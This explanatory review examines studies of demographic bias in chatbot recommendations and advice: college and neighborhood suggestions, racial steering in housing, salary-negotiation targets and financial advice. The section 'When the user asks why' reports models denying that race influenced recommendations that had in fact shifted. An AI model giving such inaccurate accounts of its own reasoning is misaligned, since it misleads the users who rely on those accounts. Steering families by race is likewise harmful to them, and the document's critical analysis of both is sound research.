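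### Gemini and personality

Sah and colleagues applied FaiRLLM's measures to Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 1,000 singers, 1,000 directors and lists of 25 titles. Their main result compares song recommendations for users described as African, American or Asian. Using Jaccard similarity, they found an SNSR of 0.1363 and an SNSV of 0.0507. The difference by religion was larger, with an SNSR of 0.348.

The two main figures, a range of 0.1363 and a standard deviation (SNSV) of 0.0507, are incompatible for three groups. Three numbers with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.0556, the value when one lies exactly halfway between the others. Either the researchers compared more groups than they list or one of the figures is wrong. Their SERP* and PRAG* results for Gemini's films are also identical, to four decimal places, to those that Zhang and colleagues published for ChatGPT's songs. This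 is almost certainly a copying error, and those results should not be used. The Jaccard results do not have this problem and suggest that Gemini's recommendations also depended on the stated attribute, though the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

Sah and colleagues also propose a score for how evenly a model treats users with different personalities. If sim(p) is the similarity for personality prompt p,

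PAFS = 1 − average of |sim(p) − mean similarity|

A higher score is supposed to mean fairer recommendations, but the formula has the same weakness as SNSR. Similarities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 give a score of 0.933, while much lower similarities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 give 0.993.

An earlier paper, *PerFairX* (Sah, 2025), tested whether mentioning personality makes recommendations suit users better. Sah inferred five personality traits from the genres in a user's history, then asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek for 15 films or songs. In the neutral prompt, he asked for popular titles for a general audience. An example personality prompt describes an introvert who prefers "thoughtful, emotional stories". This describes a taste as well as a personality, and either could change the list.

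One measure of fit compared the user's traits with traits inferred from the recommended genres. For films, it rose from 0.280 to 0.848 for DeepSeek and fell slightly for ChatGPT, from 0.749 to 0.739. A second measure, which counted recommended genres associated with the user's traits, fell for both models, from 0.713 to 0.336 for DeepSeek and from 0.709 to 0.407 for ChatGPT. Whether DeepSeek's recommendations improved therefore depends on the measure used. The results cover only five user profiles for films and five for music, and Sah did not ask those users whether they liked the recommendations.

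Sah's SNSR and SNSV also differ from FaiRLLM's. He divides the number of shared titles by the length of the list, so two five-item lists that share three titles score 0.60 instead of 0.43. His SNSV is a true variance, which for similarities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 is 0.007 instead of 0.08. A reader who compared the published scores without checking the formulas could mistake the lower SNSV for a large improvement in fairness.

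## Telling stereotyping from personalization

Comparing lists can establish that a chatbot recommends different films to women and men, but not that it should stop. Many people want suggestions that fit them, and some of what makes a suggestion fit varies with gender, race or age. The case against group differences rests on three claims:

- Belonging to a group does not reveal what an individual likes.
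- The user did not ask for the group to count.
- The changed list gives the user fewer options, or worse ones.

When all three are true, the difference is hard to defend. But each of them fails in some cases.

### The three claims and the replies

Suppose that 30% of women and 15% of men want to watch a romance tonight. A chatbot that knows only that the user is a woman will make slightly better recommendations if it takes this difference into account. But a list of only romances would disappoint the other 70% of women. A group's tendency can therefore justify adding an option, but it rarely justifies removing the others.

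The information is weaker when the chatbot has to guess the group. If only 80% of the users it classifies as women are women, 27% of them want a romance (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15%). *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, notes that a name is an unreliable guide to a person's demographic attributes, which is a reason to ignore it, but that using those attributes might still serve users better on average.

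The tendency may also be false or exaggerated, since a model learns it from what people write about a group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) concludes that demographic profiles lead models to stereotype users rather than personalize answers. Real conversation history partly offset the stereotyping, especially where it was worst. The paper recommends judging personalization by whether it preserves differences between individuals, not by how well it matches the group.

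The wording of a request often makes clear whether the user asked for personalization. A user would have no reason to write "Keep in mind that I am Black" unless they wanted it to affect the answer. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that ignoring such a statement would deny the user a service that other people get without asking, because the model's default answers already suit them. Someone who mentions volunteering for a charity in a Black neighborhood has not asked for personalization, and may not be Black.

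Other cases are less clear. A chatbot may choose films for a user based on her age, which she gave it months ago to get a running plan. When Kantharuban and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT's memory was on by default, so a stored fact could affect an answer without the user having decided that it should.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) turns this into a rule for testing. Its grader, a language model, gives a high bias score only to differences that the user did not request and that are irrelevant to the question. The second condition is necessary because people seldom list every fact they want an adviser to consider. However, it does not settle cases where people disagree about what is relevant, such as whether race is relevant to choosing a college.

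Any list of five colleges leaves out thousands, so the objection that a group gets fewer or worse options has force only if its list leaves out more than other groups' lists, or leaves out things its members would have wanted. Recommendations can also do harm when every user is satisfied. If a chatbot sends each family to a neighborhood of its own race, the city will be more segregated even if every family likes its new home.

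### Universities and neighborhoods

Kantharuban and colleagues tested how much race affects models' recommendations for two major decisions. They generated about 120,000 requests, 8,600 for each task on each of seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all seven. In one task, a high school senior gave their grades and test scores and asked for five US universities. In the other, a new graduate gave a budget and a means of transport and asked for five neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago.

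Some requests contained no sign of race. Others contained one of three signals:

- **Dialect.** The user wrote in a way associated with a racial group, as in "I be in school".
- **Associated entities.** The user mentioned a sport, club, job, hobby or amenity that is stereotypically linked to a group. The researchers got these by asking each model for examples, then removed any that the model listed for more than one group.
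- **Stated race.** The request ended with "Keep in mind that I am" and a race.

To measure the effect, the researchers looked up the population of each recommended place in government statistics and computed the mean share. For a list R and a group g, this is

Mean share = (1/|R|) × Σ (people of group g in r ÷ all people in r), summed over the places r in R

If the five universities on a list are 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20% Black, the mean share for a Black student is 10%. These are the averages for GPT-4o, where each row gives the share of the user's own race:

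| User | No signal | Dialect | Associated entities | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, universities | 9.4% | 9.5% | 14.0% | 27.6% |
| Hispanic, universities | 13.0% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Asian, universities | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 7.9% |
| White, universities | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Black, neighborhoods | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic, neighborhoods | 35.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 47.1% |
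| Asian, neighborhoods | 10.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| White, neighborhoods | 39.2% | 38.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

Stating a race had the largest effect. When Black students stated theirs, the models recommended historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), which were founded before 1964 and whose main mission is to educate Black Americans. Replacing a college that is 9% Black with one that is 84% Black raises the mean Black enrollment share of a five-college list by 15 percentage points, so GPT-4o's rise of 18 points could come from little more than one HBCU per list. Recommending an HBCU to a student who asked the model to keep race in mind looks more like personalization than stereotyping.

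The shift after a user mentions an associated entity is more troubling, because the user did not mention race. However, the neighborhood requests could include the sentence "I really want to live near" followed by an amenity. If that amenity is mostly found in Black neighborhoods, recommending them is a correct answer. The university requests are a better test of stereotyping, since club membership has little bearing on where someone should study. In those requests, entities associated with Black users raised the mean share by a modest 2 to 5 points in six of the seven models, but did not raise it in GPT-4o mini.

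Dialect barely changed the recommendation lists. Kantharuban and colleagues also ranked the words most distinctive of the explanations for each group, and found that users who differed only in dialect got different selling points. Hispanic students more often heard about lenient admissions, and Black students about opportunities to work. But this method produces twenty top words for each group even if the groups hardly differ, and the top words for White users include "dominoes-friendly" and "karaoke".

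White users got lists close to the neutral list whatever they revealed. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that removing every sign of identity removes the stereotypes but leaves answers that suit White users best. The university figures support this only weakly, because a share that starts at 78% has little room to rise. In the neighborhood lists, the share of White residents started at 39% and still did not rise when users told GPT-4o they were White. But two lists can have the same share without having any neighborhoods in common. The conclusion also assumes that people are better served by places where more residents share their race, which is the kind of assumption the researchers criticize when a model makes it.

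They also checked whether stating a race narrows the options. Llama 3.1 70B recommended few neighborhoods to Black users, and these contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while the ones Gemini recommended contained over half. For users of every race, including White users, every model's recommendations were less varied than the places where people of that race live. The gap between groups was small in GPT-4o, which scored 0.49 for Black users and 0.55 for White users on a scale where 1 means that every neighborhood comes up equally often. Most of that model's lack of variety therefore affects users regardless of race.

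Implicit cues still affect newer models. In 2026 tests of film recommendations, Yan and colleagues found similar shifts. They also found that telling a model to ignore demographics occasionally made the stereotyping worse.

### When the user asks why

After each list, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" and required a yes or no answer. The models usually answered yes when a user who was not White had stated their race, but did so at most 7.7% of the time when the race was only implied.

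Many of the denials were about lists that had shifted. When GPT-4o denied that race had influenced the neighborhoods it recommended to Black users, those neighborhoods were on average 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% for neutral requests. When it admitted an influence, the figure was 35.6%. The researchers report significant shifts in every model for users who were not White, even when the model denied an influence. Their table shows an exception, however. When GPT-4o mini denied an influence on its university lists for Black users, the lists averaged 11.18%, compared with 11.17% for neutral requests.

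An average above the neutral level doesn't show which denials were false, since race may have changed only some of the lists. The yes-or-no format also didn't allow an answer such as "your club did". And a model has no access to a record of its own computation, so even an accurate answer is weak evidence of the cause.

A company could give users a more reliable explanation without asking the model. The software that assembles the prompt can display every stored fact it added and rerun the request without one of them to show what changes. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies which deploy models should disclose information about users and personalization. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) goes further and proposes user profiles that people can inspect, correct and take from one service to another.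 Neither proposal would reveal an influence that comes from the user's own wording, such as a mention of a club.

### Housing and racial steering

US law limits how far a housing adviser may tailor suggestions to race. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability and family status. It also prohibits steering, in which an agent directs buyers to different areas because of one of these characteristics. Buyers do not have to prove that the homes they were shown were worse. In a paired test for steering, investigators send two people of different races but similar finances and needs to the same agent and compare what each is shown.

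Liu, So and colleagues (2024) found in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 tended to steer Black and White users toward neighborhoods where their own race was the majority, especially in more segregated cities. It also often steered people with government rent vouchers toward areas with fewer opportunities. Its recommendations for users who didn't state their race were most like those for White users, as Kantharuban and colleagues also found.

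Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, repeated the test on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 2, all of which are now old. The researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination. Each request asked for five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York for a buyer who was Black, Hispanic, White or of unstated race. Some requests gave no other information, some added one of four sets of preferences, and some added a set of preferences and also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities before answering. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, which produced 20,160 answers.

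For each race, the researchers correlated the share of a zip code's residents who were of that race with how often a model recommended the zip code. When the request gave only a race, in every combination of race and city at least one model favored same-race areas. For Black buyers, generally only one model did, except in Los Angeles, where more did.

Adding preferences usually increased the number of models that steered. In the clearest example, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black families looking for a home in Chicago to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures. Families with identical wishes who were Hispanic, White or of unstated race mostly got zip codes on the North Side, which generally scored higher. This meets all three parts of the objection, because the families' wishes did not differ, nobody asked for a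 Black neighborhood, and the South Side areas offered less.

When buyers wanted a low price and a short commute, models showed little steering in cities other than Houston. In Houston, models given a Black buyer's preferences sometimes favored areas with fewer Black residents. An audit that covers only one city or one kind of buyer could therefore miss a model's steering.

The correlations need careful interpretation because the researchers calculated each one separately. If a model recommends the same mostly White zip codes to everyone, the correlation for White buyers will be high even if the model steers nobody. In Houston, when models had to infer the buyer's priorities, their recommendations for Black and Hispanic buyers also leaned toward White areas. Direct comparisons between buyers, like the one in Chicago, are better evidence.

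Samad and colleagues call this steering unsolicited, although every buyer in the comparison had stated a race. Kantharuban and colleagues treat a stated race as a sign that the user wants it considered. Wording may explain part of the disagreement, since "keep in mind" is a clear request, unlike a bare statement of race. The standards also differ. Under a paired test, a real estate agent who learns that a buyer is Black must still offer the same areas, while a college adviser who learns that a student is Black may reasonably mention HBCUs.

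It is not settled how the Act applies to chatbots. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* discusses how the use of these models could lead to liability under fair housing law. Courts recognize both disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which means that a neutral policy has unequal effects. In 2026 the US housing department proposed a rule withdrawing its disparate impact standard, but had not finalized it when Samad and colleagues wrote. The rule would matter most for systems that never receive a buyer's race but still produce unequal results.

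### Replaying real requests under different names

Eloundou and colleagues studied the whole range of what people ask ChatGPT, using 1.1 million English requests from its paying users, mostly from late 2023. They took the first message of each chat and had OpenAI's models answer it again, as if the user had a different name. They could not replay whole conversations, because a user's second message depends on the first answer. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time.

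The researchers used GPT-4o to grade pairs of answers, one generated for a woman's name and one for a man's, without showing which was which. GPT-4o judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. Earlier, when the prompt included the names, GPT-4o had labeled nearly every difference harmful, even after the researchers swapped the names.

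A single pair can look stereotyped by chance. One user asked for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If both names get each kind of answer half the time, a quarter of the pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man. Another quarter will have the reverse. The measure therefore subtracts one from the other:

Net rate = (share of pairs with a harmful stereotype) − (share of pairs with the reverse)

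Here the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0. If women got education 70% of the time and men 40%, the net rate would be (0.7 × 0.6) − (0.3 × 0.4) = 30%. The actual bias was sensitive to small changes in wording. The difference between the two names disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some" in the ECE request.

On a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. It was higher for open-ended tasks. For "write a story", GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%, while the newer models' rates stayed below 1% on every task. GPT-4o also rated the answers on nine aspects of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and its ratings showed no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

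Rates also depended on how the model received the name. They were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. The model received the profile with an instruction that the information was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

Harmful racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender ones by this measure. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, since a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. But the racial results are less certain, because the grader agreed less with people about race. On samples of public requests, its ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.86 for gender. For comparisons with White names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and 0.34 for Hispanic names. Eloundou and colleagues say that graders from other companies did not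 agree substantially better with people, but Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 for Hispanic names and did about as well as GPT-4o on the rest.

OpenAI still uses a version of the test. According to the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI gave the model more than 600 requests, such as "Write a fairytale", after the user had given their name. It chose requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, and used GPT-4o as the grader. The test compares only men's and women's names, so it doesn't measure racial bias. OpenAI shows the results in a chart and gives no figures in the text.

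OpenAI considers these requests about ten times harder than normal use, so it divides the score by ten to estimate everyday bias. That ratio may not hold for GPT-5.6. Requests chosen because an older model handled them badly may not be the ones a newer model handles badly. If so, dividing by ten would make the newer model look less biased than it is.

### Why both results can be right

The shift of 18 percentage points in one study and the rate below 0.1% in the other measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

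| | Kantharuban and colleagues | Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Synthetic, all for universities or neighborhoods | Real, on any subject |
| Cue | Dialect, associated entities or stated race | First name |
| Outcome | Racial makeup of the recommended places | Harmful stereotypes, as judged by GPT-4o |

Most real requests don't ask for recommendations, and a request to debug code gives a stereotype little chance to appear. Kantharuban and colleagues estimate that about 1% of the queries in WildChat, a public collection of chats, ask for a recommendation. If a tenth of those produced a harmful pair and no other request did, the overall rate would be 0.1%. The average can therefore be low even if one kind of request has a serious problem, although for gender, OpenAI also found low rates within individual tasks.

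A first name is also a much weaker cue than "Keep in mind that I am Black". Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group shift answers differently, and they suggest treating such results as responses to a particular signal rather than to race or gender in general. This interpretation fits the two studies. Neither tested the other's cues, and even Kantharuban and colleagues found almost no effect from dialect.

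Finally, OpenAI's measure misses any difference that its grader, GPT-4o, rates as harmless. If a Black student gets one HBCU among five good universities, the mean share rises sharply, but GPT-4o may not label this a harmful stereotype. The mean share, however, doesn't distinguish a welcome suggestion from an insulting one.

### A university, a restaurant and a screening test

Two students with the same grades and budget ask for five universities, and one adds, "Keep in mind that I'm Black." Including a historically Black college or university (HBCU) answers her request. Listing only HBCUs would assume that she wants nothing else, and she might not hear about an engineering program that is recommended to the other student. An auditor could therefore check both what was added to her list and whether the universities that suit her grades and budget are still on it. If she had only mentioned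 her basketball team, there would be no reason to change the list.

In the restaurant case, a user whose stored name is Mei Chen asks where to eat tonight and gets three Chinese restaurants. She didn't ask for Chinese food, and her name is weak evidence of what she wants to eat. The harm is small because she can ask again, but she would get the same guess in every city she visits. If she had written, "I'm from Chengdu and I miss the food", a list without a Sichuan restaurant would be a bad answer.

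Taste matters little in medical screening. The cancer screening tests someone is due for depend on their age and anatomy, whether or not they asked the chatbot to consider these. Cervical screening is for people who have a cervix, so giving everyone the same list would make the advice worse. But a first name is not good enough evidence of anatomy, because a woman may have had a hysterectomy and a transgender man may still need the test. The chatbot should ask about the medical facts that determine the answer and say which of them led to each test it recommends.

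## Differences in career, money and health advice

Advice about pay or investments is often a number, such as the salary to request or the share of savings to put in stocks. Differences in the advice given to different users are therefore easier to measure than differences between lists of films. But a higher number isn't always better. A candidate who asks for too much may lose the offer, and someone who will need their savings next year shouldn't hold them in stocks.

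### Negotiating a job offer

ChatGPT users in the United States send nearly 3 million messages a day about pay, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026). *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) used two experiments, with 86,000 requests in total, to test whether women and men get the same answers.

The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests, modeled on how professionals in executive courses had used an AI negotiation coach. Each request included the candidate's gender, age (35 or 45) and occupation (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant), but little else about them. The average salary target was $2,408 higher for men than for women, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

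In the second experiment, each of four models received 20,000 requests that signaled gender only through a first name and matching pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, $1,594. The average was $5,820, but Born and colleagues warn that the average depends on how much weight each model gets. In standard deviations, the gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. If the recommendations are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman 54% of the time with the smallest of these gaps and 65% of the time with the largest.

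The models also suggested that women and men negotiate for different things. In the open-ended advice, answers to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, 69% of the mentions of parental leave, and 39% of the mentions of stock options or other equity. These percentages don't measure how often women received each suggestion. For example, women's share of the mentions of childcare support would also be 80% if it came up in 4% of the answers to women and 1% of the answers to men.

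The second experiment measured priorities more precisely by having the models rank the same 25 terms for every candidate. The table shows some of the largest differences. An odds ratio of 2.32 means that a term with an even chance of reaching the top half of a man's list would have about a 70% chance of reaching the top half of a woman's.

| Ranked higher for women | Odds ratio | Ranked higher for men | Odds ratio |
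|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Stock options or equity | 1.64 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Relocation assistance | 1.59 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance package | 1.37 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Salary increases | 1.33 |

Because a term can rise in a ranking only if another falls, part of men's apparent priority for equity may be a side effect of remote work and parental leave moving up women's lists. But the differences follow traditional gender roles. The researchers had 500 US adults rate how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women compared with men (a correlation of 0.71 in size).

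Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average preferences to candidates who had not mentioned children or any preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They are responding to the defense that women may, on average, care more about flexible work, so the advice suits more of them. They also cite research in which the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw what those terms would cost them over a career. A preference for flexible work would also not explain why the models advise men to request a higher salary for the same job, unless that advice rests on an assumption that women would trade pay for flexibility.

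The experiments did not test whether anyone follows the advice or obtains the suggested target, so the lower targets given to women may not lead them to obtain less than men.

### Other audits of career advice

Born and colleagues chose only names that sound White, so their results do not cover race. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested sex, ethnicity and migrant status with four older models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each prompt, the user stated one attribute, named a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver, and asked what salary to request at the start of a negotiation, as a single dollar figure. The researchers repeated each prompt 30 times.

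Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 (27.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 20. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates. The researchers then combined the attributes with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. These counts measure how often figures differed, not by how much, so they can't be compared with the dollar gaps that Born and colleagues found.

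The same study shows that a model's results on other tasks are a poor guide to its advice. When the researchers assigned the model an identity and gave it a multiple-choice knowledge test, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference. When a user asked whether their own answer to such a question was right, the user's sex sometimes mattered. In every significant case, the model accepted women's answers, including wrong ones, more often than men's, which is the reverse of the pattern for salaries.

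Earlier audits relied mainly on names and pronouns. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that first names could change the hiring decisions and salaries that models recommended, although this advice was for employers rather than job seekers. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models for advice about dealing with a named person, such as when negotiating to buy a car. Names associated with Black women led to the worst outcomes for the person named. Geiger and colleagues (2025) asked four versions of ChatGPT for an opening figure in a salary negotiation. All four gave figures that varied by gender, but less than they varied by the candidate's university or degree subject.

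### Indian salaries

Nair and colleagues extended this kind of test to India, with nine models and 39,150 prompts about starting salaries, raises, counteroffers and freelance prices in the technology sector. Each prompt described a person's qualifications or work in some detail and added one of 87 identities, which covered caste, religion, region, gender, disability and whether the person came from a city or a village. The researchers compared answers a and b to two prompts that differed only in identity:

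Gap = |a − b| ÷ [(a + b)/2] × 100%

If a model suggests a 10% raise to one person and a 12% raise to the other, the gap is the difference divided by the average of the two, 2/11, or 18%. The average gap was 20.2%, ranging from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India.

The average does not show that any group lost 20%. The formula ignores which of the two people got the higher figure, so random changes add to the gap instead of canceling out. A model that switched between 10% and 12% at random would have an average gap of about 9% without favoring anyone. The researchers reduced randomness by having the models choose the most probable token, but small changes in wording can still alter an answer.

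They therefore also used Kendall's W to measure how consistently each model ranked the identities across prompts. It is 0 if the rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average in English, at 0.274. Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest gaps and the least consistent rankings, so their answers look more unstable than consistently biased. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps but favored the same groups more often.

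The models also differed in which groups they gave higher figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher figures to Jains than to Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated the religions about equally. Kimi K2.5 gave non-binary people the highest figures and men the lowest. When the researchers wrote the prompts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, DeepSeek's average gap rose from 27% to 39% and Claude Haiku's fell from 14% to 9%.

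### A lifetime of financial advice

Researchers wrote the prompts in all of these salary studies. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write their own, and kept the prompts from 952 of them. Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest their savings. Nearly half had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

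The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. Each simulated person starts at 22 with no savings. Every year, the program draws a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answers the prompt, and a smaller model converts the answer into amounts to spend and to invest in bonds, stock funds, individual stocks and other risky assets. The program then draws that year's investment returns and any change in pay or employment, and updates the person's finances.

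Much of the advice was sound by the standards of economic theory. Nearly all the simulated people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the share of their savings in stocks fell after about age 45. Almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30. A third of the real respondents owned no stocks, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000.

The advice also had weaknesses. When simulated people lost their jobs and their income fell by about half, GPT-5.2 told them to cut spending by roughly as much, although they had savings for such an emergency. It almost never recommended that retirees withdraw more than 4% of their savings a year. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra showed a similar general pattern.

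Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation once with only women's prompts and once with only men's, keeping pay, job losses and investment returns the same. Average wealth at age 60 was $60,000, or 4.1%, lower with women's prompts (the figure in the paper's introduction is around 5%). Savings were nearly identical, but the share of wealth in stocks averaged 2.9 percentage points lower. Stocks earn more on average but can lose much of their value, so the women's portfolios were also somewhat safer.

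Other differences between users mattered about as much as gender. Wealth at 60 was 4.1% lower with prompts from people who had made a mistake on a short test of financial knowledge, and 5.7% lower with prompts from people who had not used AI for financial guidance. All of these figures come from simulations that assume people follow the advice exactly, every year, for nearly four decades.

### What people ask and how the model responds

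The simulation alone can't show whether women got different advice because they wrote different prompts or because GPT-5.2 treated them differently. To separate the two causes, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Half of the women's prompts therefore carried a man's label, and half of the men's carried a woman's. They then estimated

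Change in stock share = D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + S × (the label says "woman") + group average + error

Each expression in parentheses is 1 if true and 0 if false. D, which the researchers call demand, is the effect of what women write. S, which they call supply, is the effect of the label on the model's answer to the same text. The group average accounts for age, income and employment. The table shows the results for the share of savings in diversified stock funds, in percentage points. It also includes the same test for race.

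| Comparison | Effect of what people wrote | Effect of the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 | −0.54 | −1.50 |
| Black and White people | +0.66 | +0.03 | +0.69 |
| Asian and White people | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.81 |

About two-thirds of the gender gap in one year's advice about stock funds came from what people wrote, and one-third came from the model's response to the label. This split does not apply to the $60,000 difference in wealth.

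The label changes the advice on average, but by far too little for a user to notice. When the researchers sent the same prompt to GPT-5.2 five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, 12 times the effect of the label. A woman who tried her prompt once with each label could not tell from the two answers whether the label had affected the advice.

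The researchers found no effect of race labels, but their estimates do not rule out a small one. For the "Asian" label, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.51 to +0.19, so it nearly includes an effect as large as the one for gender. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may put extra effort into training models to ignore statements such as "I am Black". If so, a name or dialect could still change the advice.

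Most of the gap came from differences in what men and women asked about, which raises a different question of fairness. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe products such as certificates of deposit, which pay a fixed rate of interest. A good adviser responds to what clients ask about, but a client may ask about certificates of deposit because nobody has told her about stock funds. If the answer keeps to her question, she still won't learn about them.

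GPT-5.2 sometimes raised topics that people had not. Only 6% of people mentioned keeping cash readily available, but 84% of its answers did, mostly because it recommended an emergency fund. It could also raise stock funds with anyone whose circumstances suit them. It is harder to say whether it should do so until women and men hold them equally, because some people who ask for safe investments really want them.

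### One-word tests and human advisers

In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) gave 33 models from five companies prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less in stock funds than men. The gap persisted across companies, model generations and levels of model complexity.

With savings of $100,000, the woman would hold $1,800 less in stocks than the man. If stocks earn five percentage points a year more than the alternative, she would earn about $90 less in the first year. If she left the money invested for 40 years, she would have about 3% less than he would, but would have taken slightly less risk.

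A model can also respond to a user's occupation as if the user had stated their gender. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) asked GPT-4 for financial advice 2,400 times on behalf of people in stereotypically male or female professions. *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, by Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer, reports that people in the "feminine" professions got less risky advice in a simpler, more patronizing tone. The difference in risk is hard to attribute to gender, because professions also differ in pay and job security, which a good adviser would consider, but those factors don't justify a patronizing tone.

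Consulting a human adviser does not necessarily avoid these differences. *Gender differences in financial advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 27,000 real meetings between advisers and clients. The advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women than to men, even after the researchers accounted for risk, and less often gave women a rebate on the upfront charge for the same fund. Higher fees reduce a client's return without reducing risk, so recommending them is clearer evidence of worse advice than recommending a lower share in stocks.

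### GPT-4o's estimates for Indian savers

The largest percentages in this field come from India. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026), GPT-4o produced 31,734 pieces of financial advice for imaginary people who differed in gender, age, education, employment, caste and place of residence. It also estimated each person's current wealth, monthly income and savings, and what these would be after following the advice. Mahajan calls the sum of these three amounts "total resources".

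GPT-4o's estimate of total resources was 60.1% higher for men than for women before the advice and 46.8% higher after it. These percentages compare the model's guesses about men's and women's finances, not the effect of its advice. The model projected a gain of about 122,000 rupees for men and 98,000 for women. Women's projected gain was larger relative to their starting resources, at 59% compared with 46% for men.

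When Mahajan added one of India's 777 districts to the descriptions, the gap after the advice fell from 46.8% to 7.9%. She concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when the description leaves out where a person lives. But her tables show that everyone in the district test was 25, while the original group ranged from 18 to 70.

| People described | Men's resources after the advice, compared with women's |
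|---|---|
| All ages, no district | 46.8% higher |
| Age 25, no district | 3.6% higher (not significant) |
| Age 30, no district | 0.7% lower (not significant) |
| Age 70, no district | 48.7% higher |
| Age 25, with district | 7.9% higher |

Among 25-year-olds, the gap between men and women was small without information about the district and, if anything, larger with it. The fall from 46.8% to 7.9% is therefore not evidence that giving the location reduces bias. The overall gap came largely from older people, for whom GPT-4o estimated far more wealth. The median estimates, which are less affected by a few large values, were 120,000 rupees for men and 100,000 for women, a gap of 20%.

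Mahajan also compared India's official caste categories. After the advice, the estimate was 114,000 rupees lower for people from Scheduled Castes, which include the groups once called untouchable, than for people in the General category, who are not eligible for caste-based affirmative action. It was 113,100 rupees lower for Scheduled Tribes and 72,600 lower for Other Backward Classes. When the prompt did not mention caste, the estimate was about the same as for the General category, so GPT-4o's default user was relatively privileged.

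These estimates may partly reflect real inequality in India, but asking people what they own is more reliable than guessing from their caste. The advice also differed by caste, with government schemes mentioned in 34% of answers to people in the General category and 71% of answers to people from Scheduled Castes. Some schemes are reserved for disadvantaged castes, so mentioning them can be good advice, unless they replace suggestions that would help the person more.

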